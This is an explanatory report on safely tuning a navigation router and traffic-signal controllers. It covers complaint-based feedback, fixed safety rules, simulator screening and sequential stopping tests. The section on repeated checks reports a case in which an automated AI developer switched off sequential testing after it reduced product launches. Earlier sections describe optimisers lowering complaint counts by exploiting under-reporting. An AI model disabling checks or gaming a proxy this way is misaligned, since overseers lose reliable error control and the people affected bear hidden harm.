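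A complaint starts an investigation, and the engineer decides the outcome based on what they observe. The manual recommends taking calls seriously, since people who drive the same road every day often understand a junction surprisingly well. But FHWA warns engineers who adjust a single junction not to simply move the problem to another one. If drivers at the second junction complain less than those at the first, the agency will log fewer calls even though the problem has only moved.

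The Center for Transportation Research's *Complete Survey Results* reproduce nine agencies' answers to an informal survey from about 2018. Five said that public complaints or requests influenced which signals they retimed. Clark County in Washington retimed signals "based upon need or citizen complaint", while Hennepin County in Minnesota prioritised corridors with many requests or high crash rates. Utah's transport department instead used data from the signals themselves to help decide which areas needed new timings.

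More agencies now have such data. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) reports a February 2025 survey of the transport departments of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Of the 42 that replied, 35 used automated performance measures, which come from either signal equipment or vehicle and phone data. Twenty-six of those 35 used them to handle calls from the public and adjust signal timings. Complaints are still part of the process, but an engineer can now check many of them against a record of what the signal did.

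Few agencies watch that record continuously. Of the 33 departments with data from signal equipment, only six had it at almost all their signals. The National Academies also report that 78% of the 33 reviewed the data for timing changes only on an ad hoc basis, while four reviewed it at least weekly. An ad hoc review needs a prompt, and a driver's call is an obvious candidate.

### A car that adapts to its passenger's complaints

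A system can also use complaints to adapt to its user. In *User-Driven Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a way for an autonomous car to learn a passenger's route preferences from their complaints. The car scores each route on travel distance, surroundings and road surface, and chooses the one with the highest weighted sum. The weights start out equal.

When the passenger complains, a genetic algorithm searches for new weights by keeping a population of candidates, combining and altering the better ones, and repeating the process. It favours candidates that stay close to the old weights and give more importance to the quality the passenger complained about. It also penalises candidates that would lead the car back over a stretch of road the passenger has already complained about, and this penalty outweighs the other considerations.

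Twenty volunteers from a university campus watched videos of simulated drives on three maps with four routes each. After watching the recommended route on each map, they could complain about noise, bumps or distance, say they disliked the road, or make no complaint. The algorithm used their answers to choose the route on the next map. Complaints fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and 2 on the third. The number of participants who ranked the recommended route first rose from 4 to 12 to 19.

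The rankings are better evidence than the complaint counts because participants compared routes on the same map, so a generally pleasant map would not raise a route's rank. But Zhang and colleagues describe no control group that kept the equal weights throughout. Equal weights might also have picked the favourite route on the later maps, and a control group would have let the researchers separate that effect from the adaptation.

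The study also avoided most of the reporting problem because it had three advantages that a city-wide router lacks. The researchers invited complaints from every participant immediately after each recommended route, so nobody had to find out where to report or go out of their way to do it. Three of the four complaints participants could choose named a cause, which a yes-or-no value in CrowdNav does not. Because the car adapted to one person at a time, it could not reduce complaints by shifting harm to someone less likely to complain.

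The complaints provide little information about delay because the videos lasted 40 to 80 seconds and a longer route had no consequences for the viewer, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also left safety and other qualities out of the specific complaints viewers could make, choosing three qualities that people could perceive directly and the simulator could easily reproduce.

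More generally, complaints can fail to reveal danger. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, collects complaints from vehicle owners to help it find defects. An owner can report that their brakes failed, but a driver whom the router sent through a more dangerous junction usually arrives safely and has nothing to report. If a configuration doubled the risk of a crash from one in 100,000 trips to two, a trial of 5,000 trips would still have a 90% chance of passing without a crash, and drivers who enjoyed the faster route might complain less.

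### Alarm, objective or constraint

How much damage reporting bias does depends on what the operator uses complaints for.

An operator can use a complaint as an alarm that shows where to look. A false alarm takes up an engineer's time but need not change the configuration. But the operator learns nothing about places where people don't complain, and may send help first to those who complain most. Liu and colleagues estimated that New York's most dangerous tree problems took about two days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, partly because problems in Queens were reported more slowly. They suggest that a city should schedule extra inspections where reporting is slow, and a navigation service could sensibly do the same.

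When the complaint count is the objective, the optimiser favours any configuration that lowers it, for whatever reason. It can exploit differences in reporting rates between areas without any data on those rates. If a configuration produces 200 bad trips but only 20 complaints, the optimiser records the 20 complaints and continues searching nearby. The longer it searches, the more likely it is to find configurations that benefit from under-reporting.

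Using the complaint rate as a constraint puts less optimisation pressure on it than using it as an objective. The optimiser minimises trip overhead and uses the complaint rate only to rule out configurations, so reducing complaints that are already within the limit does not improve its result. But the right limit depends on how often drivers report bad trips. If a driver complains about a bad trip with probability $r$, a limit of $\ell$ on the complaint rate allows up to a fraction $\ell/r$ of trips to be bad. In CrowdNav, $\ell = 12\%$ and $r = 50\%$, so up to 24% of trips can be bad. If real drivers reported only 10% of bad trips, the complaint rate would be about 10% even when every trip was bad. The 12% limit would then almost never rule out a configuration, and a statistical test on the number of complaints could not fix this.

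Using the complaint rate as either an objective or a constraint also gives the operator a reason to make complaining harder. If an app moves its complaint button behind two menus and a login page, $r$ may fall by half. The complaint rate then falls by half too, and the operator can report a success or run riskier trials under the same limit. A designer could cause the same result unintentionally by testing several versions of the complaint form and keeping the one with the fewest complaints. The effect can't appear in CrowdNav, because none of its seven settings changes the complaint rule. On a real service, the complaint form should stay outside the optimiser's control and should not change during a search.

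### What to measure alongside complaints

The operator can estimate the reporting probability by asking a random sample of drivers about their trips. Suppose that 5,000 trips produce 60 unprompted complaints, while 24 of 200 sampled drivers say the service gave them a bad route. That suggests about 600 bad trips in total and a reporting probability of 10%. With only 200 answers, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 16%. Drivers who ignore the question may also differ from those who answer. Even so, the operator would learn that a 12% limit on unprompted complaints was close to useless. Repeating the survey by area would show whether drivers in some areas report less than others.

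The service already has trip times, so it can measure delay without waiting for complaints. It can calculate the share of trips above 2.5, the overhead that the slowest 5% of trips exceed, and the minutes lost compared with the baseline. It should calculate these for each area as well as for the whole city. In the worked case, a count by area would have shown bad trips rising from 100 to 200 as complaints fell. Trip times from the service's own users still leave out other road users, who may also have no way to complain to the service.

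Similar measures exist for traffic signals. The National Academies list the delay on each approach to a junction, the length of the queue and the number of split failures, in which the green ends before the waiting cars have got through. Engineers also use the share of vehicles that arrive during the green. These figures would help a navigation operator see whether a trial configuration was sending too many cars through one junction, even if the drivers never complained.

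Direct measurements can also be wrong. A faulty detector can keep triggering a green light for an empty road, and a driver who phones about that light may alert the agency to a fault that has corrupted its data. Complaints can also concern something that nobody thought to measure, such as a route that is fast but frightening to drive at night. This is the best reason to collect them, but CrowdNav's rule omits such complaints because it derives every complaint from a trip time that the operator already has.

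## Limits fixed before the search begins

Complaints and trip times reach the operator only after drivers have made the trips. But engineers often know enough about a system to rule out some settings before the first trial, so no driver has to experience them.

### Restricting what the optimiser may try

The simplest restriction is a bound on each setting. CrowdNav's optimiser searches only within ranges its designers chose, so route randomisation never exceeds 0.3 and at most 30% of the service's cars act as explorers. Narrower bounds protect drivers better but may exclude the best configuration. With seven settings, halving every range leaves less than 1% of the original search space.

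Bounds limit each setting separately, so they miss harm that arises from a combination. When Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tested CrowdNav with 750 cars, all using the service, the interaction between exploration percentage and data freshness threshold had the most significant effect on trip overhead. Many explorers with a low threshold is plausibly a bad pairing, because the router would discard much of the data from the explorers' detours before other drivers benefit. An operator could forbid that pairing with a rule that exploration above 0.2, to use illustrative numbers, requires a threshold of at least 300. The optimiser could still try high exploration with a high threshold, or a low threshold with less exploration.

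The operator can also limit the change from one trial to the next. Let $A$ be the configurations that satisfy the bounds and the rules on combinations, and let $\delta_i$ be the largest permitted change in setting $i$. The optimiser then chooses

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x\in A}\ \mathrm{EI}(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_i - x_{t,i}| \le \delta_i \ \text{ for every } i .$$

In the earlier invented example, a route randomisation of 0.10 gave a median overhead of 1.50, and the optimiser chose 0.19 next. If randomisation can change by at most 0.05 from its current value of 0.10, the best permitted choice is 0.15. According to the model, the chance of an overhead above 1.70 then falls from about 20% to 6%, while the expected improvement falls only from 0.048 to 0.041.

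However, several small steps in the same direction can reach any configuration in $A$. The cap only slows the approach to a bad region, which helps if the trials on the way give some warning. They may not, since a small change can be enough to jam a busy street. The cap also should not apply to a return to the baseline, or drivers would have to sit through several intermediate trials after a bad one.

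The software that applies configurations to the router can check all these limits without a statistical model and reject any request that breaks them. But the optimiser has to learn from trials which configurations satisfy a limit on the complaint rate.

### Signal timings that keep cars apart

Traffic signals show why there have to be limits that an optimiser cannot change. It can reduce delay by changing how long each direction has a green light, but other timings exist to prevent collisions.

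Minimum green is the shortest time a green light may last. It gives waiting drivers time to react and move off, and prevents a change back to red so soon that it surprises them. Pedestrians who cross during the same green often need longer.

The yellow light gives approaching drivers time to stop or to reach the junction. A standard formula for its length on a level road is

$$Y = t + \frac{v}{2a},$$

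where $t$ is the driver's reaction time, $v$ the approach speed and $a$ a comfortable rate of braking. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 3.05 m/s², the yellow should last about 3.3 seconds. A driver needs about 45 metres to stop comfortably from that speed, and a car covers the same distance in 3.3 seconds. Anyone too close to stop can therefore reach the stop line before the red. If the yellow lasted only two seconds, the car would cover 28 metres. A driver between 28 and 45 metres away could neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time. Engineers call this stretch of road the dilemma zone.

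During the all-red clearance time, every direction has a red light so that the last cars can leave the junction. The usual formula for this time is the width of the junction plus the length of a car, divided by the car's speed. For a 20-metre junction and a 6-metre car travelling at 50 km/h, this gives about 1.9 seconds.

The conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit in many US signal cabinets, is a separate device that guards against conflicting greens by sensing the voltage on the wires to the lamps. Engineers program it with the greens that may safely be on together. If it detects a forbidden pair for about half a second, it overrides the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights. Because it checks the lamp voltage, it works whether the cause is a wiring fault, a software bug or an optimiser's bad request.

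*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) describes a simulated controller that divides the work in a similar way in software. Every four seconds, a learning program requests the next green. A separate phase controller switches only if the timing rules allow it, with a minimum green of 20 seconds and a maximum of 50. It then inserts a fixed three-second yellow, which the learning program cannot select or shorten. The software supports all-red time, but the experiments used none, so these rules would not be enough for the 20-metre junction above.

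### Why a penalty for delay is the wrong place for safety

Clearance times cause delay, so an optimiser that minimises delay will tend to shorten them. Suppose a 90-second signal cycle contains four changes of direction. Cutting two seconds from each change frees eight seconds for green lights, or 9% of the cycle. Trips get faster in the first trial, but the extra crashes may not appear for months.

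The operator could add a penalty for crashes to the objective, but crashes are too rare to guide the search. Even if a configuration doubled the risk, most trials would have no crashes and so no penalty.

A penalty also lets the optimiser accept more crashes if they save enough time. If one crash counts as 1,000 hours of delay, a configuration that saves a minute on each of 100,000 trips saves 1,667 hours, so the optimiser would choose it even if it caused an extra crash. A higher penalty increases the time that must be saved but doesn't remove the trade-off. If the optimiser learns the penalty only from experience, someone has to be in a crash before it can learn.

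Engineers also trade safety against delay when they write fixed rules. A permitted left turn, for example, lets drivers turn through gaps in oncoming traffic. It causes less delay than a separate green arrow but makes collisions more likely. Fixed rules are useful because engineers can make this trade before the search, using more crash data than a short trial could provide, from many junctions over many years. The rules can still be wrong or out of date, so someone has to review them.

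### Enforced rules and learned penalties

An enforced rule blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. A learned penalty still allows the action but lowers the controller's score, so the controller tends to choose it less often. Two research projects on traffic signals compared these approaches using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards.

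*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022) focuses on permitted left turns. A conflict monitor can't help here because turning and oncoming drivers are allowed to have green lights at the same time. *SafeLight* turns US signal-timing guidelines into a set of rules. Under one rule, a permitted left turn is unsafe when the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph.

SafeLight adds safety rules to a learning controller in several ways. SafeLight-Act checks each action and turns the left-turn signal red if a permitted turn would be unsafe. SafeLight-R subtracts a penalty from the controller's reward when its preferences depart from the safe ones. SafeLight-Loss adds a similar penalty to the function that the controller minimises during training.

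The tests ran in SUMO, on an artificial junction and a model of one in Cologne. SUMO's drivers normally avoid collisions, so the researchers made them more likely to ignore conflicting vehicles already in the junction. The original controller, which was designed only to reduce waiting, caused more collisions than fixed signal timings in every setting. SafeLight-Act caused about 94% fewer collisions than the original controller at the artificial junction and 86% fewer in Cologne, while SafeLight-R caused over 99% fewer at the artificial junction.

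The researchers also combined their methods with another learning algorithm. The table gives averages over ten runs at the artificial junction.

| Controller | Treatment of unsafe left turns | Average delay | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLight-Act | Enforced rule | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight-R | Penalty in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| SafeLight-Loss | Penalty in training | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| Original learning controller | None | 10.66 | 24.5 |
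| Fixed timings | No learning | 27.38 | 7.0 |

A learned penalty produced slightly fewer collisions than an enforced rule. Du and colleagues report that in some collisions under SafeLight-Act, the version with the enforced rule, a left-turning car had entered on green and an oncoming car drove in on yellow. In others, a car that entered on yellow was still in the junction after the light turned red. The rule covered permitted left turns but not the change from yellow to red. Adequate all-red time addresses the second kind directly. The paper's claim that filtering actions "can guarantee safety" holds only for the dangers the filter covers.

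The table describes controllers after training, but a live optimiser also exposes drivers to risky settings during the search. SafeLight-Act has an advantage there because its rule applies from the first action, and it maintained strong safety performance throughout training. A controller with a learned penalty has to learn during the search which actions to avoid. The collision counts depend on how aggressive the researchers made the simulated drivers, so they can be used to rank controllers under the same conditions but not to predict crashes at a real junction.

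At TU Dresden, Zhou, Nousch and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Traffic Signal Control via Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller for a junction with trams, buses and cars. It tries to reduce passenger delay and congestion while avoiding emergency braking. The researchers counted a hazardous incident whenever a green turned yellow and a vehicle within 40 metres of the stop line braked as hard as it could. The controller predicts the long-term reward $Q$ and the hazard cost $Q_C$ of each action, and chooses the action with the highest value of

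$$Q-\lambda Q_C .$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the controller weighs the predicted hazard, $Q_C$. Training raises $\lambda$ when incidents exceed a chosen average and lowers it when they fall below that average. Suppose switching the signal now has $Q=-10$ and $Q_C=0.4$, while waiting has $Q=-12$ and no predicted hazard. The controller switches when $\lambda$ is below 5 and waits when it is above 5. An enforced rule against the switch would block it at any value of $\lambda$.

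In ten hours of simulated traffic, the controller caused 48 emergency-braking incidents. A similar controller with a mask, which removes forbidden actions from its choices, caused 76. The paper reports the difference as 22, but it is 28. Zhou and colleagues suggest that masking may cope badly with several hard constraints at once. They don't list what the mask forbade, so the cause may be missing rules more than poor enforcement.

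A later paper from TU Dresden, *Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* (2025), added limits on green time and on how often the controller may skip a phase. In simulation, its controller produced shorter queues and less public transport delay than the controllers it was compared with. The abstract says that it "ensures traffic safety". That claim is too strong for the learned part of the method, because a penalty makes unsafe switches less frequent but still possible.

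Learning the right penalty also takes time. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) notes that an earlier method of setting the multiplier may need many iterations to estimate violations accurately, and adds a separate cost estimator to speed this up. On a real road, drivers would experience the violations that occurred during those iterations.

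A sensible design can use enforced rules to set the clearance times and exclude conflicting greens, and a penalty to discourage awkward switches among the remaining actions.

### Screening configurations in a simulator

An operator can also test configurations in a simulator and reject the worst before trying any on the road. The simulated tests don't affect drivers, but how reliably they identify bad configurations depends on the simulator's accuracy.

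A simulator may reject a configuration that would have worked well, so that drivers lose a possible improvement, or it may pass one that is harmful on the road. A safety margin makes it less likely that a harmful configuration passes. If the simulated overhead differs from the real one by at most $\varepsilon$, and the operator wants a real overhead of at most $L$, only configurations with a simulated overhead of at most $L-\varepsilon$ should pass. With a limit of 1.70 and a possible error of 0.10, the cut-off is 1.60.

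Finding $\varepsilon$ is difficult. The operator can compare the simulator with the road at the baseline configuration, but the error may be much larger elsewhere. For example, a simulator that assumes every explorer follows the router's directions may be accurate when 2% of cars are explorers and badly wrong at 30%, because real drivers may abandon the service after repeated detours. The configurations furthest from normal operation need screening most, but the operator has the least data for checking the simulator there. A margin for trip overhead also doesn't limit crash risk.

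### CrowdNav's 128 short trials

The 2018 CrowdNav method used screening to decide which settings to explore longer. It tested all 128 combinations of the settings' lowest and highest values, a full factorial design.

The analyst estimates the effect of one setting by comparing the average overhead of the 64 trials at its highest value with that of the 64 at its lowest. The same 128 trials are used for all seven settings and their interactions, so each trial can be short. An analysis of variance then tests which effects are too large to attribute to chance. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues found three significant effects with fewer than 100 trip overheads per trial, or fewer than 12,800 in total, which is less data than three ordinary trials of 5,000 trips would produce.

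The researchers then tested the method in a new traffic situation, with 300 cars using the service and 300 others. They had no earlier data for it, so they pooled the screening results from three other situations. Static information weight had the most significant effect, followed by data freshness threshold. The optimiser used three trials on the weight and two on the threshold, and left the other five settings at defaults based on the screening.

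With five trials each, the search after screening found a configuration with lower overhead than an ordinary Bayesian search of all seven settings did ($p=0.013$). With 20 trials, the ordinary search did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screening therefore seems most useful when the operator can run very few trials. Nobody had measured whether it reduces drivers' annoyance, however. In *Cost-Aware Stage-Based Experimentation*, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues described the effect of fewer trials on experimentation cost as ongoing work.

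Choosing the most influential settings gives the optimiser the best chance of a quick improvement, but bad values for these settings can harm drivers more than bad values for less influential ones.

Testing only the extremes can also mislead. Suppose the median overhead is 1.60 with no route randomisation, 1.50 at 0.10 and 1.60 at 0.30. The screening compares only the two ends, finds no effect and drops the setting from the search. The default it suggests is then one of the two ends, both of which are worse than 0.10. In the 2018 experiment, all five defaults were at the bottom of their ranges.

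Running the screening on real drivers would defeat much of its purpose. Every one of the 128 configurations has all seven settings at an extreme, and 32 of them combine the highest route randomisation with the highest share of explorers. The trips used for measurement would be only a small part of the exposure. If the operator discarded the first 1,000 trips after each change while the new configuration took effect, drivers would make another 128,000 trips under extreme settings, more than in 25 ordinary trials. A fractional design, which tests a half or a quarter of the combinations, would need fewer trips but would still use the extremes and would detect fewer interactions. The full screening therefore belongs in a simulator, and live checks can start near the baseline.

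### When EU law treats road-traffic AI as high-risk

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, which include those intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret a safety component as one that directly protects people or property against physical harm, and exclude systems that only optimise efficiency or cost.

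In the European Commission's draft examples, an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights directly affects road safety, while an analytics platform that doesn't directly trigger changes in traffic management is not a safety component. None of the road-traffic examples is a navigation service. A service like CrowdNav would probably not qualify as high-risk, because it chooses routes to shorten trips and has no protective function. The analytics platform is an imperfect comparison, though, because CrowdNav does change where cars go. If a road authority used it to keep traffic away from a collapsed bridge, the case for calling it a safety component would be much stronger.

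The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems of this kind tested outside a regulatory sandbox, Article 60 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires an approved test plan, registration and human oversight. Participants must give informed consent and be able to withdraw, though it is not obvious how a city would obtain consent from everyone who drives through a test junction. The operator must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may normally last up to six months and can be extended once by the same period. These rules apply to tests before a system enters service, so an optimiser that keeps experimenting afterwards would fall under the ordinary high-risk duties instead. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that a July 2026 amendment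 strengthened the provisions on real-world testing.

The same amendment postponed the main high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

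## Stopping a harmful trial early

Some bad configurations will get past the bounds, the rules and the simulator. An operator can limit the damage by watching each trial and ending it once the evidence of harm is strong enough. Setting that threshold is a statistical problem, because some drivers complain under every configuration and a few complaints close together may be chance.

### CrowdNav's 12% rule

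The 2018 CrowdNav method releases each new configuration gradually. At first only a fraction of the cars, such as 10%, use it, while the rest stay on a default configuration. The share then rises to 20%, 30% and so on. After every ten trips by cars in the trial, the software runs a binomial test on the complaints. The test calculates the probability of getting at least that many complaints if the true complaint rate were 12%. If that probability is below 5%, the software aborts the trial and the optimiser moves on to its next configuration.

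The code that Gerostathopoulos and colleagues published assumes that the next ten trips will have the same complaint rate as the trips so far, and tests the projected total rather than the complaints actually received. Late in a trial this makes almost no difference, but at the first check it doubles the apparent evidence. Three complaints in ten trips become six in twenty, which is enough to abort. Without the projection, four complaints would be needed. At a true rate of exactly 12%, three or more complaints in ten trips occur 10.9% of the time, so the first check alone has more than twice the intended 5% chance of a false alarm.

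The rule is less likely to stop a good configuration. At a true complaint rate of 4%, the first check aborts the trial 0.6% of the time, and later checks add little to that chance. The rule's larger weakness is how many complaints it allows. A configuration with a complaint rate of 8% would usually run for all 5,000 trips and produce about 400 complaints, 200 more than a baseline at 4%.

Gradual release helps when a trial stops early. If CrowdNav has 500 cars and the software aborts at the 10% stage, at most 50 drivers are partway through a bad route, instead of 500. If the trial runs to the end, gradual release does not reduce the number of bad trips, because the optimiser still needs its 5,000 results. Collecting them with a tenth of the cars takes ten times as long.

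The evaluation in the second half of the paper compared searches with and without screening. It gives no count of aborted trials or complaints avoided, so the 12% rule is a reasonable proposal whose benefit nobody has measured.

### The winner must beat the baseline

When the search has used up its trials, the method compares the best configuration with the baseline. A one-sided t-test on the logarithms of the trip overheads checks whether the new configuration is faster. The improvement must also exceed a minimum size, because even a good change disrupts users who are used to the old configuration. In the paper's illustration, the p-value must be below 0.05 and the mean overhead must fall by at least 0.01. An improvement of 0.024 with a p-value of 0.000048 meets both conditions, so the new configuration goes to all users and becomes the baseline for that traffic situation.

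The operator should collect data from new trips for this comparison, because the best result among 20 noisy trials is partly due to luck. If all 20 configurations were exactly as good as the baseline and the operator reused the winner's results from the search, the winner would pass a 5% test for being better than the baseline about 34% of the time.

The test can also miss real improvements. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues reported a power of 72% when they used it to compare the results of their two five-trial searches, so it would miss a difference of that size in about 28% of repeated comparisons. Missing an improvement is the better error for drivers, because they keep a configuration whose effects are already familiar.

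### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A 5% significance level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only for a single test at a time fixed in advance. A CrowdNav trial of 5,000 trips has 500 checks, and at each one a random fluctuation in the complaint rate could stop the trial by mistake. Later trips cannot correct the mistake because the trial has already ended. If the true rate were exactly at the limit and the checks continued forever, a false alarm would be certain.

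In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), engineers at the streaming company Netflix, measured how often repeated checking raises false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and ran a test at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Among ordinary tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov raised false alarms in 64 comparisons and the Mann–Whitney in 57. A test designed for continuous checking raised none.

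The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the checks. With 500 checks, each would need a p-value below 0.0001. That threshold is stricter than necessary because neighbouring checks share nearly all their data, and it delays the detection of real harm. An operator can also divide the allowance unevenly. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives an example for a 14-day experiment, with a threshold of 0.0004 on each of days 4 to 13 and 0.0414 on day 14. These add up to 0.0454, so the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. But most of that allowance goes to the last day, and a rule for protecting drivers would need more of it at the start.

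People also have to stick to the schedule. *Let Them Peek* (2026) proposes a framework of planned interim checks for online experiments, and argues that having a software agent run them would keep the guarantees valid in practice. Automation doesn't solve this if the software can change the rules. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, the automated developer of an analysis system turned sequential testing on, then turned it off after a report showed far fewer product launches. Versions of the system that checked daily without sequential testing exceeded the 5% error level.

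### Wald's test on complaints

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which is built for checking after every observation. The operator names an acceptable complaint rate $p_0$ and a harmful one $p_1$. After $n$ trips with $c$ complaints, the score is the logarithm of how much better the harmful rate explains the data than the acceptable one:

$$S_n = c\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-c)\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

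Let $\alpha$ be the permitted chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the permitted chance of missing a harmful configuration. The test ends with a finding of harm when $S_n$ reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and with a finding that the configuration is acceptable when $S_n$ falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Otherwise, it continues with another trip.

Take an acceptable rate of 4%, a harmful rate of 8%, 5% false alarms and 10% misses. Each complaint adds 0.693 to the score and each trip without one subtracts 0.043. The upper limit is 2.890 and the lower is −2.251. In terms of complaint counts:

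| Trips so far | Stop as harmful | Declare acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 or more complaints | Not yet possible |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 200 | 16 or more | 8 or fewer |
| 300 | 22 or more | 14 or fewer |

At the harmful rate, the score rises by an average of $0.08\times0.693-0.92\times0.043\approx0.0163$ per trip. It ends at the upper limit 90% of the time and at the lower limit 10% of the time, so Wald's approximation for the average number of trips is

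$$\mathbb{E}[N]\approx\frac{0.9\times2.890-0.1\times2.251}{0.0163}\approx146 .$$

The true average is slightly higher, because the last complaint usually pushes the score past the limit. At the acceptable rate, the average is about 152 trips. A single test at a fixed time would need about 280 trips for the same error rates, and a full CrowdNav trial has 5,000. The test ends sooner for worse configurations, taking about 63 trips on average at a complaint rate of 12%.

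Compared with a 4% baseline, a configuration with an 8% complaint rate produces about six extra complaints in 146 trips and 200 in 5,000 trips. If monitoring ends when the test declares a configuration acceptable, the 10% of harmful configurations that the test misses run for the full 5,000 trips. These cause about four-fifths of all the excess complaints from harmful trials, so the miss rate deserves more attention than the average stopping time.

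The operator can avoid most of this by dropping the lower limit. The optimiser already needs 5,000 trips from any promising configuration, so the monitor can run throughout and stop the trial only if the ratio of the two likelihoods reaches 20. At the acceptable rate, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next trip equals its present value. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the operator checks. At the harmful rate, the average number of trips before the trial stops rises from 146 to about 184, but almost no harmful trial would reach 5,000.

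### Comparing every trip time with a baseline group

Wald's test needs a value for the acceptable complaint rate, but on a real road that rate changes with the weather and the time of day. The alternative is to run the baseline alongside the trial and compare the two groups. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of a measurement, so their test can detect a group of very slow cases even when the average has not changed.

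Applied to CrowdNav, their method starts from the share of trips in each group with an overhead at or below $x$, for every $x$. It surrounds each curve with a band of half-width

$$\varepsilon_n = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(en)+0.8\ln(3224/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trips in that group so far. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, both true curves stay inside their bands at every moment of the trial. If the trial's band lies wholly below the baseline's at any $x$, then too few trips under the new configuration are that fast, and the software raises an alarm. A second rule ends the test without an alarm once the bands are tight enough to exclude any difference larger than a tolerance that the operator has chosen.

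This generality requires a lot of data. With $\alpha=5\%$ and 500 trips in each group, the curves must differ by 25 percentage points somewhere before the test raises an alarm. With 5,000 trips in each, 8 points are enough, while a one-time version of the test would need only 4. Under CrowdNav's complaint rule, a rise in complaints from 4% to 8% means a rise in slow trips from 8% to 16%, an 8-point gap. Unless the configuration also shifts the rest of the distribution, this test would therefore need the whole trial to detect a harm that Wald's test finds in about 150 trips. An operator could run both, splitting the false-alarm allowance between them.

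### Trips stuck in the same jam

These tests assume independent trips, but a jam delays many cars together. In the example above, five complaints in the first 18 trips are enough for Wald's test to indicate harm. If trips were independent, a configuration with a 4% complaint rate would produce that many about once in 1,800 trials. But if a lorry breaks down and the jam holds up ten drivers in the trial, it produces five complaints on average, which could end the trial of a good configuration.

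Dependence between trips can also lead the test to accept a harmful trial. A trial that begins in a quiet half-hour may collect 53 trips without a complaint, which is enough for the trial to pass.

Gerostathopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that when trips are dependent, the test results look more certain than they are. If the dependence lasts for a known number of trips, say ten, they suggest using only every tenth trip. In the example, the average time to a decision at the harmful rate would then grow from 146 trips to nearly 1,500, exposing drivers to the harmful setting for longer. A block bootstrap makes better use of the data. It estimates how much the complaint rate varies by chance by resampling whole stretches of consecutive trips, which keeps trips from the same jam together. The operator has to do this in advance, with data from the baseline, and the blocks must be longer than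 a typical jam.

### The slowest trips report last

A CrowdNav car reports its overhead and any complaint when it arrives. Suppose 500 cars set off together on trips that would take ten minutes on empty roads. Under a harmful configuration, 420 of them arrive after 15 minutes and 80 after half an hour. The slow trips should produce about 40 complaints, or 8% of all trips. But at minute 15 the monitor has 420 reports and no complaints. Wald's test would have accepted the configuration at the 53rd report. The version without a lower limit would keep running, but those 420 reports would have lowered its score by 17.9, and it would take about 26 complaints to offset that. By then, the 420 cars have started new trips under the same configuration.

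Discarding the first results while a change takes effect, as CrowdNav's software can, removes much of this bias. But it leaves drivers unmonitored at the start of the trial, when nobody yet knows how bad the configuration is.

Each trip should enter the test at the same age, 2.5 times its empty-road duration after departure, whether or not it has finished. If a trip that takes ten minutes on an empty road is still under way after 25 minutes, it has already passed an overhead of 2.5, and the service can count it as slow at once. This matters most for the worst trips, since a car with an overhead of 30 would not arrive and report for five hours. Fast trips should also be held until the same age, because counting them on arrival would bias the early data towards good results. In the example, the monitor would receive all 500 results at minute 25, and 16% of them would be slow.

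Counting slow trips directly also speeds up the decision. If a slow-trip share of 8% is acceptable and 16% is harmful, Wald's test needs about 69 trips on average instead of 146, and the result does not depend on whether drivers complain.

Online companies have the same problem with sales and software crashes. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) extends continuous checking to outcomes that arrive late, when the change under test may alter the delay. In a simulation of 500 users, the new version brings in revenue sooner but each sale is worth less, so it leads at first and the old version later overtakes it. The method's intervals cover the true difference in revenue so far at every moment in 99% of 200 repetitions, against a target of 95%.

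Such an interval covers only what has happened so far, which limits how well it can protect drivers. At minute 15 in the CrowdNav example, it would correctly show no increase in complaints up to that moment, but it would not predict the 40 complaints still to come from drivers on the road. Lindon and Kallus leave the decision to the experimenter and suggest that in many cases monitoring should continue until every unit has been observed for a set period, as the 25-minute rule requires.

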